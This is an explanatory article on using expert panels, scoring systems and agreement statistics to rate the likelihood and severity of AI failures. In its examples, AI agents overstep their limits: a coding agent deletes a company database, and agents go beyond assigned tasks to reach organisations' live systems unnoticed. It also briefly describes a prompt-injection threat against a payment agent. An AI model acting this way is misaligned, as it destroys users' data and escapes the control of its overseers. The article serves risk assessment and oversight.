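# Structured expert judgement for rating the severity and likelihood of AI failures

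## Why rare AI failures are rated by expert panels

Structured expert judgement, also called expert elicitation, is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities and other quantities from specialists when there is too little data to calculate them. An organiser usually recruits a panel of experts, who each give their own estimates, and then pools the estimates, combining them into one by a mathematical rule. Nuclear engineers, seismologists and climate scientists have used such panels for decades. More recently, researchers have used them for AI failures that have rarely or never happened, since nobody wants to wait for enough failures to measure them directly.

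In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). A coding agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out software tasks. A manager at another company about to give such an agent the same access needs to know how often this kind of failure will happen, how bad it will be, and how far to trust those two estimates. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI, also wants risk assessments to guide mitigation, for example by comparing the estimated risk with a tolerance level or threshold.

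A test run does not give the manager those answers. An agent could complete a thousand test tasks without a deletion even if its true rate is one in several thousand, and a widely used agent performs far more tasks than that.

Counts of real incidents have other gaps. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report from a data-security software vendor, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news summary of the same research, gives the wider tally of 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. Real damage occurred in 137 cases, and in 65 of those the cause was deleted data. These figures don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out at companies over the same period. The counts are also incomplete. The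 Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* describes agents that went beyond their assigned research and evaluation tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. None of the organisations had noticed the intrusions, which would be missing from any count if the developers had not found them in internal reviews.

### The three parts of a risk

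Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method from Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI that splits the risk from one scenario into three factors:

risk = F × P × H

F is the frequency of the triggering event, P is the probability that the chain of events then runs to completion, and H is the harm if it does.

A billing accident can be divided into a trigger, a chain of failures and the resulting harm. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. The trigger was a corrupted ledger value encountered by a financial company's accounting agent. A formatting tool then failed, the agent kept trying to fix the record instead of stopping, and nobody intervened for more than 15,000 paid calls. The harm was about $50,000, plus some disrupted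 transactions. If, to use invented figures, a similar company had 200 corrupted records a year, each with a 1 in 500 chance of setting off the whole chain, it would expect 0.4 accidents a year. At $50,000 each, the expected loss would be $20,000 a year.

The split is useful because the factors require different knowledge. The company may be able to get F from its logs and H from its accountants, but P usually requires someone's judgement. The split also shows severity separately from the product. Few boards would treat a $20,000 loss every year like a $20 million loss once in a thousand years, though the product is $20,000 a year for both.

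P is often the product of the probabilities of several steps, and treating those steps as independent can make it far too low. Three steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each have a joint probability of 1 in 1,000 if they are independent, but close to 1 in 10 if a single weakness causes all three. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling the dependence is laborious because the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from ten for five parameters to forty-five for ten.

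To get the total risk of a system, an assessor adds up F × P × H over all the scenarios identified. A scenario that nobody thought of contributes zero to the sum, however likely or harmful it is.

### Probability, calibration, coverage and reliability

If a chain of events has run to completion once or never, P cannot be an observed frequency. An expert instead gives a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they expect the event given the available evidence. Two competent people can hold different degrees of belief about the same event, but anyone can score them once the outcome is known.

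A common rule is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. An expert who says 0.2 scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the event occurs. The rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

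and this is smallest when p equals q.

A single score is weak evidence of an expert's skill, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Over many questions, one can check *calibration*, the match between the expert's stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an expert assigns a 10% probability to each of fifty events and about five happen, the expert is well calibrated at that level. If fifteen happen, the probabilities were too low.

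Experts often give a range instead of a single number. In a 90% probability interval, the expert gives a low and a high value and is 90% sure that the truth lies between them. *Interval coverage* is the share of such intervals that contain the truth. If an expert gives twenty 90% intervals, about eighteen should contain it. If only eleven do, coverage is 55% and the expert's ranges are much too narrow.

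Coverage has a second meaning in this field, unrelated to intervals. A failure mode is one distinct way in which an AI system can fail or cause harm, and *failure coverage* is the share of a system's failure modes that a group of testers or raters has found. If a system has 40 failure modes and the testers find 24, their failure coverage is 60%. In practice, nobody knows the full set of failure modes. A panel can have excellent interval coverage on every question it is asked and still miss the worst failure because no question was about it.

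*Reliability* is how closely a second rater or panel would reproduce the result. If two panels separately sort thirty failure modes into five severity levels and agree on twenty-seven of them, their ratings are highly reliable, but both panels could still be wrong.

The gap between reliable and right matters most for pooled estimates. Suppose each expert's estimate of a small probability, on a logarithmic scale, is off by an error *b* that all the experts share plus an individual error with variance σ². If the individual errors are independent, the average of n experts has an expected squared error of

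b² + σ²/n.

Adding experts reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the error they share. If the shared error makes every estimate ten times too low, and the individual errors have a standard deviation of one factor of ten, panels of sixteen will typically land within a factor of about 1.8 of a common centre. The panels will look consistent even though that centre is ten times too low. Shared errors are easy to imagine for AI, because the experts read the same incident reports, and those reports leave out the intrusions that nobody noticed.

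### The nuclear precedents

The best-known early procedure is Delphi, which Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others developed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers between rounds. In an early application, experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount, a question on which there was no data.

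The framework for using such estimates then came from nuclear power. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a trigger, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Engineers assign a probability to each branch and multiply the probabilities along a path to estimate how likely that sequence of events is.

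In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's general method but concluded that its error bounds were much too narrow. The Commission's later assessment, published in 1990 as NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and used expert elicitation much more formally. Where experiments and computer codes left important questions open, the project team put them to panels of specialists and recorded each expert's probability distribution and the reasons for it.

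### Why AI is harder

A nuclear engineer can begin a risk assessment with a list of parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of power infrastructure, where an assessor maps the generators, transformers and breakers and how they connect, then combines their known or modelled failure rates. A neural network cannot be divided into components with their own failure rates. It may also fail in ways its designers had not anticipated, for instance by satisfying its objective in an unintended way. Jackson and colleagues point out that any model of AI risk covers only a few scenarios from a very large space, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. Asking the panel more carefully about the chosen scenarios will not fix this failure coverage problem.

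AI systems also change faster than studies can track them. Developers fine-tune and replace models, and attackers and defenders adjust their methods from month to month, while a risk model usually describes one attack against one assumed defence at a single point in time. A reactor assessment can stay useful for years because the reactor changes little, but customers may have stopped using the assessed version of an AI agent by the time the panel reports.

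Expert panels are also needed because there are few outcomes to check estimates against. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes of most concern have not occurred, and Jackson and colleagues find that the near misses are poorly documented. Estimating how much AI adds to the success of cyberattacks requires data on attacks made without it, and that data will be harder to get as attackers adopt AI in ways that leave no obvious trace.

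In the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, when failure data are missing. This seems sensible, since a decision can depend on whether the likelihood is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but almost never on whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,300. Choosing the band still requires judgement.

There are serious objections to relying on panels at all. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues argue that elicitation is increasingly used partly to make up for evaluations that measure the wrong things, and they warn that relying heavily on it moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement without reducing it. Experts also struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from, and few people know both AI and a subject such as cyberattacks in depth. These are good reasons to improve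 the evaluations but weaker reasons to do without panels, because a company that releases an agent has acted on some estimate of the risk whether or not anyone wrote it down, and others can at least check a written estimate.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

In Europe, developers of the most advanced models now have a regulatory reason to produce such estimates. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and its chairs drafted it assuming that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

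The central clause is Measure 3.4, which the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduces in full. Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least "state of the art". They can, for example, give a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". A Brier score requires a numerical probability, so it can't be computed for "moderate", and two companies that both use the word may mean probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

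The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, without naming a method, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what it would be. The chapter lists expert panels under Measure 3.1, as one of eight example methods for gathering background information, alongside web searches and market analyses. Measure 3.4 has no rule on how many experts to ask, how to pool their answers or whether to test them first. The chapter is stricter about model evaluations. Its quality standard for them includes reproducibility, and its examples of good practice include reporting how far human annotators agree. Measure 3.4 has no similar requirement that a second panel should reach about the same estimate.

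The decision also depends only loosely on the estimate. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do and may add risk estimates to the definition. They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can meet that condition in substance only if earlier assessments contained numbers and someone compared them with what happened.

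## Defining the failure and rating its severity

Nobody can check an estimate against what later happened unless the question was clear. The question "How likely is our coding agent to delete important data?" is too vague. One expert may imagine the loss of a single file during the first year, and another the agent wiping the customer database during one task. Their answers could differ by a factor of a thousand even if they agree completely about the agent.

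### Writing a question that has an answer

A question for a panel has to fix six things:

- the event, in terms that someone could later check
- the system, including the model version, its tools and the safeguards around it
- the users, and what they use the system for
- the time span
- the unit of exposure, such as a task, a user or a year
- what the expert should assume has already happened

For a company that is about to give a coding agent access to its live database, a usable version would be:

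> Suppose the company lets the agent version it tested in September 2026 change its live customer database, with its current backups and approval rules in place. During 2027 its 40 engineers give the agent 20,000 routine maintenance tasks, and no attacker interferes. In how many of those tasks will the agent delete or overwrite at least 1,000 customer records that the company cannot restore within 24 hours?

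The limits of 1,000 records and 24 hours are arbitrary, but the company's logs can show whether a deletion crossed them.

Leaving out the unit of exposure can cause very large errors. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 per task expects two such deletions in the year's 20,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one deletion during the year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000, or about 86%. Two panel members who hold the same view could therefore write 0.01% and 86%.

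Experts also need to know which earlier steps to assume have already happened. Suppose the agent meets a corrupted record in one task out of ten, and deletes data in one out of a hundred of those tasks. The organiser needs the 1 in 100 figure so that they can multiply it by the frequency of corrupted records. If the question is unclear, an expert may give the overall figure of 1 in 1,000, and the organiser will then count the rarity of corrupted records twice.

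The panel needs a fuller description of the system than the model's name. Jackson and colleagues want risk models to also cover the tools, interfaces and surrounding software. In the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors record the version, the date they accessed it, the estimate's time period (one year or five, for example) and whether the assessment covers a single build or a whole product line. An estimate for a single build goes out of date quickly, but an estimate that includes future releases also requires the panel to guess what the developer will build.

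A very precise question covers only a small part of what could go wrong, so an assessor needs many questions that do not overlap. Overlap is hard to avoid. Jackson and colleagues note that even the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries. If one question is about agents deleting data and another is about agents exceeding their permissions, a deletion that exceeds an agent's permissions belongs to both, and an assessor who adds up the risks will count it twice.

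### Severity scales

The simplest severity scale is a short list of ordered levels. The research group MIT FutureTech, for example, uses five, from negligible to catastrophic. Raters find such levels easy to use but can't tell from them how much worse level 4 is than level 3. A scale in deaths or dollars gives the size of the harm, but experts may have no basis for an exact figure, and some harms, such as a loss of public trust, have no obvious price.

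Bands by order of magnitude are a compromise between the two. Wisakanto and colleagues define six severity bands, each with thresholds for several kinds of harm:

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
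| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The bands get wider towards the top. Level 2 starts at 20 times as many deaths as level 1, and level 6 starts at about 143 times as many as level 5. The thresholds are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 21 × 34, 21 × 34 × 55, and so on). Wisakanto and colleagues justify this scaling on the grounds that AI harms can cascade through society.

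Raters should check the table before using it. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, one death corresponds to $10 million in damage, so the $40 billion at level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion. A rater who used the printed figure would put a $100 billion loss at level 4, when it probably belongs at level 3. The framework's thresholds for job losses also fall from 12 million people at level 4 to 15,000 at level 5, which can't be right.

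The scale is also meant for harm to society. The $50,000 bill from the accounting agent's repeated calls is 200 times too small for level 1. A company rating its own agents would need lower bands, perhaps starting at $1,000 and rising by factors of ten.

The framework has eight likelihood bands that each span a factor of ten, from "1 in 10 or more" down to "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million". A ninth, for the practically impossible, covers anything below 1 in a trillion, so the four orders of magnitude between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million have no band. The unit of exposure is also unclear, because the main text defines the bands as probabilities over the assessment period but a note to the table explains them as odds per attempt.

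The framework lists familiar events to help assessors picture each band, but several are in the wrong band. The chance of rolling a double six three times in a row is 1 in 46,656, but the framework lists it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. It also swaps two poker hands, putting four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200) in a rarer band than a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000). Reference events are a good idea, but an expert who relied on these could be wrong by one or two bands.

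Security specialists have their own scales for software flaws, the best known of which is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3.1, in which an analyst picks a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether a user has to do something first. A fixed formula turns these values into a score from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as High and 9.0 or more as Critical. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, stresses that the score measures severity and not risk, so a flaw can score 9.8 even if nobody ever attacks it.

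CVSS has no metric for an agent's autonomy or memory. OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, is developing an AI counterpart called AIVSS and released version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The security analysis *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applies version 0.5 to AP2, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for things under a signed mandate from the user. Raters first give a threat its CVSS score. They then mark ten "agentic" factors, such as tool use, memory and unpredictability, as 0, 0.5 or 1 and add them up. The final score is

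AIVSS = (CVSS + agentic sum) / 2 × threat maturity × mitigation factor.

One threat is that an attacker plants text in a product catalogue to mislead the agent before the user signs. This threat has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an agentic sum of 6.5. Its threat maturity is 0.97, the value for attacks that researchers have demonstrated but not seen in use. With no credit for safeguards, the final multiplier is 1, so the result is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 × 1 = 7.2, or High.

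Because of the averaging in this formula, a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and an agentic sum of 0 would score only 4.9, which is Medium. The lower score does not make the flaw less harmful, so a company should not use the AIVSS score alone to decide what to fix first.

A label such as "critical" also means different things on different scales. In *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, six threats rated Critical under OWASP's older Risk Rating method and none did under CVSS. One reason is that OWASP's method counts the attacker's motive, while CVSS counts whether a user has to take part in the attack. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other scoring systems and found almost no agreement beyond chance. Some of this disagreement is expected, since one of the three, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers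 are to exploit a flaw rather than how severe it is.

### What an average level hides

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of expert ratings, averages the level numbers when experts spread their probability over several severity levels. In its example, a risk has a 20% chance of being negligible (level 1), 30% minor (2), 30% substantial (3), 15% severe (4) and 5% catastrophic (5). Multiplying each level number by its probability and adding the results gives an average level of 2.55.

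A second risk with a 45% chance of level 2 and a 55% chance of level 3 also averages 2.55, though it has no chance of a catastrophe. Now suppose that each level is ten times worse than the one before, so that the five levels stand for harms of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The expected harm of the first risk is

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.15 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 ≈ 683,

and that of the second is 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 100 = 59.5. The first risk is more than eleven times as bad, and 500 of its 683 units come from the 5% chance of a catastrophe.

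The chart's other axis shows the probability of substantial harm or worse, which is 50% for the first risk and 55% for the second. This axis doesn't show the difference either, and it makes the risk with far less expected harm look slightly more worrying.

The gap depends on how far apart the levels are. If each level's harm were the death threshold of the matching band among Wisakanto and colleagues' first five, the first risk would be about 460 times as bad as the second. Averaging level numbers means assuming that every step up adds the same amount of harm, so that going from severe to catastrophic is no worse than going from negligible to minor. It would be better to report the experts' probability for each level, state how much harm each level represents, and calculate the expected harm from those.

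### Risk matrices and multiplied scores

A risk matrix is a table that turns a likelihood band and a severity band into a single rating. Wisakanto and colleagues use one with ratings from 0 to 9. Leaving out the bottom row for impossible events, it looks like this:

| Probability, at least | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
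| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Very different risks can fall in the same cell of a risk matrix. A risk with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 and a severity of level 4 could have an expected number of deaths from 0.4 to 350.

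The matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one failure has a 1 in 90 chance of killing 25 people, and another has a 1 in 11,000 chance of killing 3 million. The first gets a rating of 5 and the second a rating of 4, even though the expected deaths are about 0.3 for the first and about 270 for the second, nearly a thousand times more.

Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such reversals are a general problem. He found that matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI failures probably follow this pattern, since small mistakes by agents are common and disasters are rare. A matrix may still be useful for a first sort of several hundred failure modes, but not for choosing between two that both look serious.

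Multiplying scores causes similar trouble. In failure mode and effects analysis, an old engineering method, a team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three numbers. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems* (2024) explains that OWASP's Risk Rating also multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score, then assigns the label from a matrix.

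It makes sense to multiply probabilities by dollar losses, but not severity levels by frequency levels. If each point on both scales stands for a factor of ten, the scores are logarithms and should be added. A failure with severity 5 and frequency 5 has a product of 25 and a sum of 10, while one with severity 9 and frequency 2 has a product of 18 and a sum of 11. The second failure therefore has ten times the expected harm, but a team that ranked failures by product would deal with it after the first.

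### Measuring agreement between raters

All these calculations depend on ratings that another group of raters would roughly reproduce. The obvious check is the percentage of cases in which two raters agree, but it can mislead when nearly all the ratings are the same. Suppose two raters judge 100 AI outputs. They both call 95 harmless and one harmful, and they disagree on the other four. They agree on 96% of the outputs, but on only one of the five that either rater called harmful.

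Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between raters on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement one would expect if someone shuffled all the ratings at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By a common convention, 0.80 is good and 0.67 is just acceptable. The two raters above have an alpha of about 0.32. If half of the outputs had been harmful and they had still disagreed on four, it would have been 0.92.

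Real ratings can also combine high raw agreement with a low alpha. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters agreed 95.57% of the time on whether a chatbot had referred to a relationship between itself and the user, but alpha was only 0.101. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha because a low alpha may reflect lopsided data more than careless raters.

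For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + all other variance).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items. The rest comes from some raters being stricter than others and from inconsistency, although some versions of the ICC ignore constant differences between raters. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.3, 70% of the variance does not come from differences between the items.

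Averaging several raters helps. If a single rater's reliability is R, the average of k raters keeps the item variance R and cuts the rest from 1 − R to (1 − R)/k. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

R_k = R / (R + (1 − R)/k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

A single-rater reliability of 0.3 becomes 0.68 with five raters and 0.81 with ten, so even fairly poor raters can produce a reproducible average.

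The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the raters share, and such an error can even raise the measured reliability. If all the raters underrate slow harms, such as the gradual loss of a skill, their shared mistake looks like a real difference between items.

### How far raters agree in practice

Even specialists can agree poorly on how safe an AI output is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems on eight factors of safety and quality. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. If these are treated as single-rater figures, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that reaching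 0.80 would take ten psychiatrists on the factor with the best agreement and 42 on the one with the worst. On one factor, agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong rating matters most. Some also gave consistently higher scores than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

Raters are much more reliable when they only have to describe what a model did. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how far a chatbot had recognised that the user was becoming delusional. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.82 for a single rater and 0.948 for the average of four. One rater gave higher scores than the others, with a mean of 2.47 against 2.09 to 2.21, but taking the median of the four ratings offset this. Rating safety or severity is harder because the rater has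 to predict what will happen to the user afterwards.

Breaking the judgement into small parts may also help. *Beyond the Mandate* tested its AIVSS scores with eight outside raters and 25 threats. The raters filled in 11 CVSS 4.0 metrics and the ten agentic factors for a fixed system design, and the researchers calculated the severity bands from their answers. Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92.3% of the time, and alpha was 0.802. With only 25 threats, however, the 95% confidence interval for alpha ran from 0.520 to 0.978, so the true agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. The method also can't show whether the formula is right, because every rater's answers went through the same one.

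Splitting a severity rating into components doesn't help if raters interpret the components differently. Wunder and colleagues had 196 CVSS users rate common vulnerabilities. On the Scope metric, which records whether an attack affects components beyond the vulnerable one, they split about 60 to 40 on every vulnerability tested. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Nine months later, 59 of the users rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Users who could answer questions about the official documentation were more accurate, though more than 30% of users had never opened it. This is fairly encouraging for anyone running a panel, because teaching panellists the definitions is much easier than giving them years of experience.

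Where on the scale raters disagree also matters. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), most disagreements about the harmfulness of model outputs were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and raters almost never chose opposite ends of the scale. If level 1 is one unit of harm and each level is ten times worse than the last, confusing levels 1 and 2 changes the estimated harm by 9 units, but confusing levels 4 and 5 changes it by 9,000. The usual agreement statistics treat the two mistakes as equally large. An organiser should therefore measure agreement on the most severe cases separately, and include enough of those cases to measure it.

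### Disagreement about values

Jafari and colleagues think averaging such ratings is a mistake. They interviewed the psychiatrists in their study and found that each had a coherent approach: one put safety first, one prioritised keeping the user engaged, and one emphasised the user's culture. If the three rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the average of 2.3 matches none of their ratings. On this view, the psychiatrists disagree about what good care is, so a larger panel would not resolve the disagreement.

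A larger panel would make the average rating more reproducible, but only if the next panel had the same mix of approaches. A panel of only safety-first psychiatrists would probably agree closely with one another but reach a different average.

But we can't tell from the ratings how much of the disagreement is about values. One psychiatrist may want the chatbot to give a crisis hotline number at once, while another fears that this will end the conversation. They may care equally about the patient and disagree about what patients do next, which is a factual question that data could settle. The psychiatrists also judged single responses without the patient's history, so each may have imagined a different patient. A more complete question would remove any disagreement this caused. With only three psychiatrists, it is also hard to tell whether they differ as individuals or because they belong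 to different schools of thought.

An organiser can separate facts from values by first asking experts for something countable, such as how many of 10,000 users in a stated condition would harm themselves within a week of reading the response. The organiser can sensibly average their answers. How much weight to give each kind of harm is a separate value judgement, which the decision-maker should state openly. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, count each death as $10 million in their scale, and a reader who rejects that figure can substitute another and recalculate.

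If experts still disagree after that, the organiser can report each group's rating and check whether the decision changes depending on which rating is used. It doesn't change if even the most lenient rating would lead the company to block a response. If only the strictest rating would, someone accountable should decide which view to follow, because averaging the ratings would settle the question without anyone having chosen between the views.

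## Running the panel with Delphi and related protocols

Even when the question about the coding agent is clear, eight specialists asked for a number in the same room may not all give their own estimates. If the most senior person says "one in a million", a colleague who was thinking of 1 in 5,000 may keep quiet. Elicitation protocols reduce this problem by controlling when the experts see each other's estimates and whether they know who gave each one.

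### Delphi step by step

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, review the evidence on Delphi, the anonymous multi-round procedure from RAND. An organiser usually works through five steps:

1. The organiser sends each expert the question and a file of evidence. A shared file makes experts less likely to rely on whichever incident they remember best. It can also create a bias, because people tend to stay close to the first figure they read (anchoring).
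2. Each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it, alone. Nobody can anchor on a colleague's number or defer to a colleague's status.
3. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, typically the median, the quartiles and the main arguments, without names. The experts then have to judge an argument on its merits, and the loudest members get no more space than the rest.
4. Each expert answers again in private. They can change their minds without losing face, because the others don't know what they said before.
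5. The facilitator repeats steps 3 and 4 until the answers are stable, then takes their mean or median. Waiting for stability instead of agreement avoids pressing people with good reasons for an unusual view to give it up.

Classical Delphi begins with an open round, in which the experts name the issues that matter and the facilitator turns their lists into questions. Most organisers skip this round to save time. For AI it may be worth keeping, because the experts may name failures the organiser had not thought of.

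Organisers often handle the stopping rule loosely. A 2014 review listed in *Sample records for delphi consensus study* covered about 98 Delphi studies that claimed to assess consensus. Researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus in 86 of them, but had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. Seventy studies ended after a fixed number of rounds. Rowe and Wright think three rounds are generally enough. In one experiment they cite, accuracy improved up to the third round and then fell, and in another it improved up to the fourth.

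### IDEA and SHELF

Experts on a Delphi panel can't question each other directly, so misunderstandings may persist through every round. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

Experts first investigate the question and give a private estimate, so they don't anchor on one another. The facilitator then shows them all the estimates and leads a discussion, asking those who gave the highest and lowest to explain their reasoning. This exposes different readings of the question and makes experts consider evidence against their own view. Next, everyone gives a second estimate, privately and anonymously, so experts need not defer to a forceful colleague. Finally, the organiser pools the second estimates by a mathematical rule.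 The experts don't try to reach a consensus, and the decision-maker can see how much disagreement remains.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose IDEA to estimate the parameters of their AI risk models, including how likely each step of a cyberattack is to succeed.

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, mainly for workshops. Experts read a dossier of evidence, and each privately gives a plausible range, then a median and quartiles. Giving the range first makes them less likely to anchor on a central value. The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and displays the curves for the group, which discusses them and ends by reaching an agreement.

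The group then agrees on one distribution, representing what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Experts can accept this distribution without giving up their own opinions, which discourages haggling. The facilitator also reads back what the distribution implies, for example a 5% chance that the agent deletes data in more than 1 in 500 tasks. If that surprises the experts, they adjust the distribution, which helps catch overconfidence.

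ISPOR (2024), a professional society for health economics, compares such protocols by the level at which experts answer (alone or as a group), how their answers are combined and how much they interact. On these and a few other points, the three differ as follows:

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final estimate from | Each expert | Each expert | The group |
| Contact between experts | Written summaries only | Facilitated discussion, online or in person | Facilitated discussion, usually in a workshop |
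| Anonymity | Throughout | For the second estimate | Little or none |
| Rounds of private estimates | Two or three, sometimes more | Two | One, before the group judgement |
| Result | Mean or median | Mathematical pool | One agreed distribution |
| Consensus | An aim in early versions, now optional | Not an aim | Necessary |
| Main weakness | Misunderstandings can survive | Vocal members can sway others | Pressure to agree |

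A SHELF group produces a distribution that an assessor can use directly in a risk model. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues object in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that agreement through discussion is hard to verify or reproduce and is prone to groupthink and overconfidence. A good facilitator can limit these problems, but the result then depends on the facilitator. Any protocol that includes discussion should ideally split the panel and compare the results, since the two groups in one workshop on AI and cyberattacks reached different results.

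### The four-part question

In IDEA, the organiser usually asks for a quantity in four parts. For the coding agent, these would be:

- What is the lowest plausible share of tasks in which the agent deletes data?
- What is the highest plausible share?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you that the true share lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts give a range before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Hemming and colleagues let experts choose their own confidence level for the range because an earlier experiment had found that this reduces overconfidence. People may find it easier to judge how likely a range is to contain the true value than to construct one that is exactly 90% likely to contain it.

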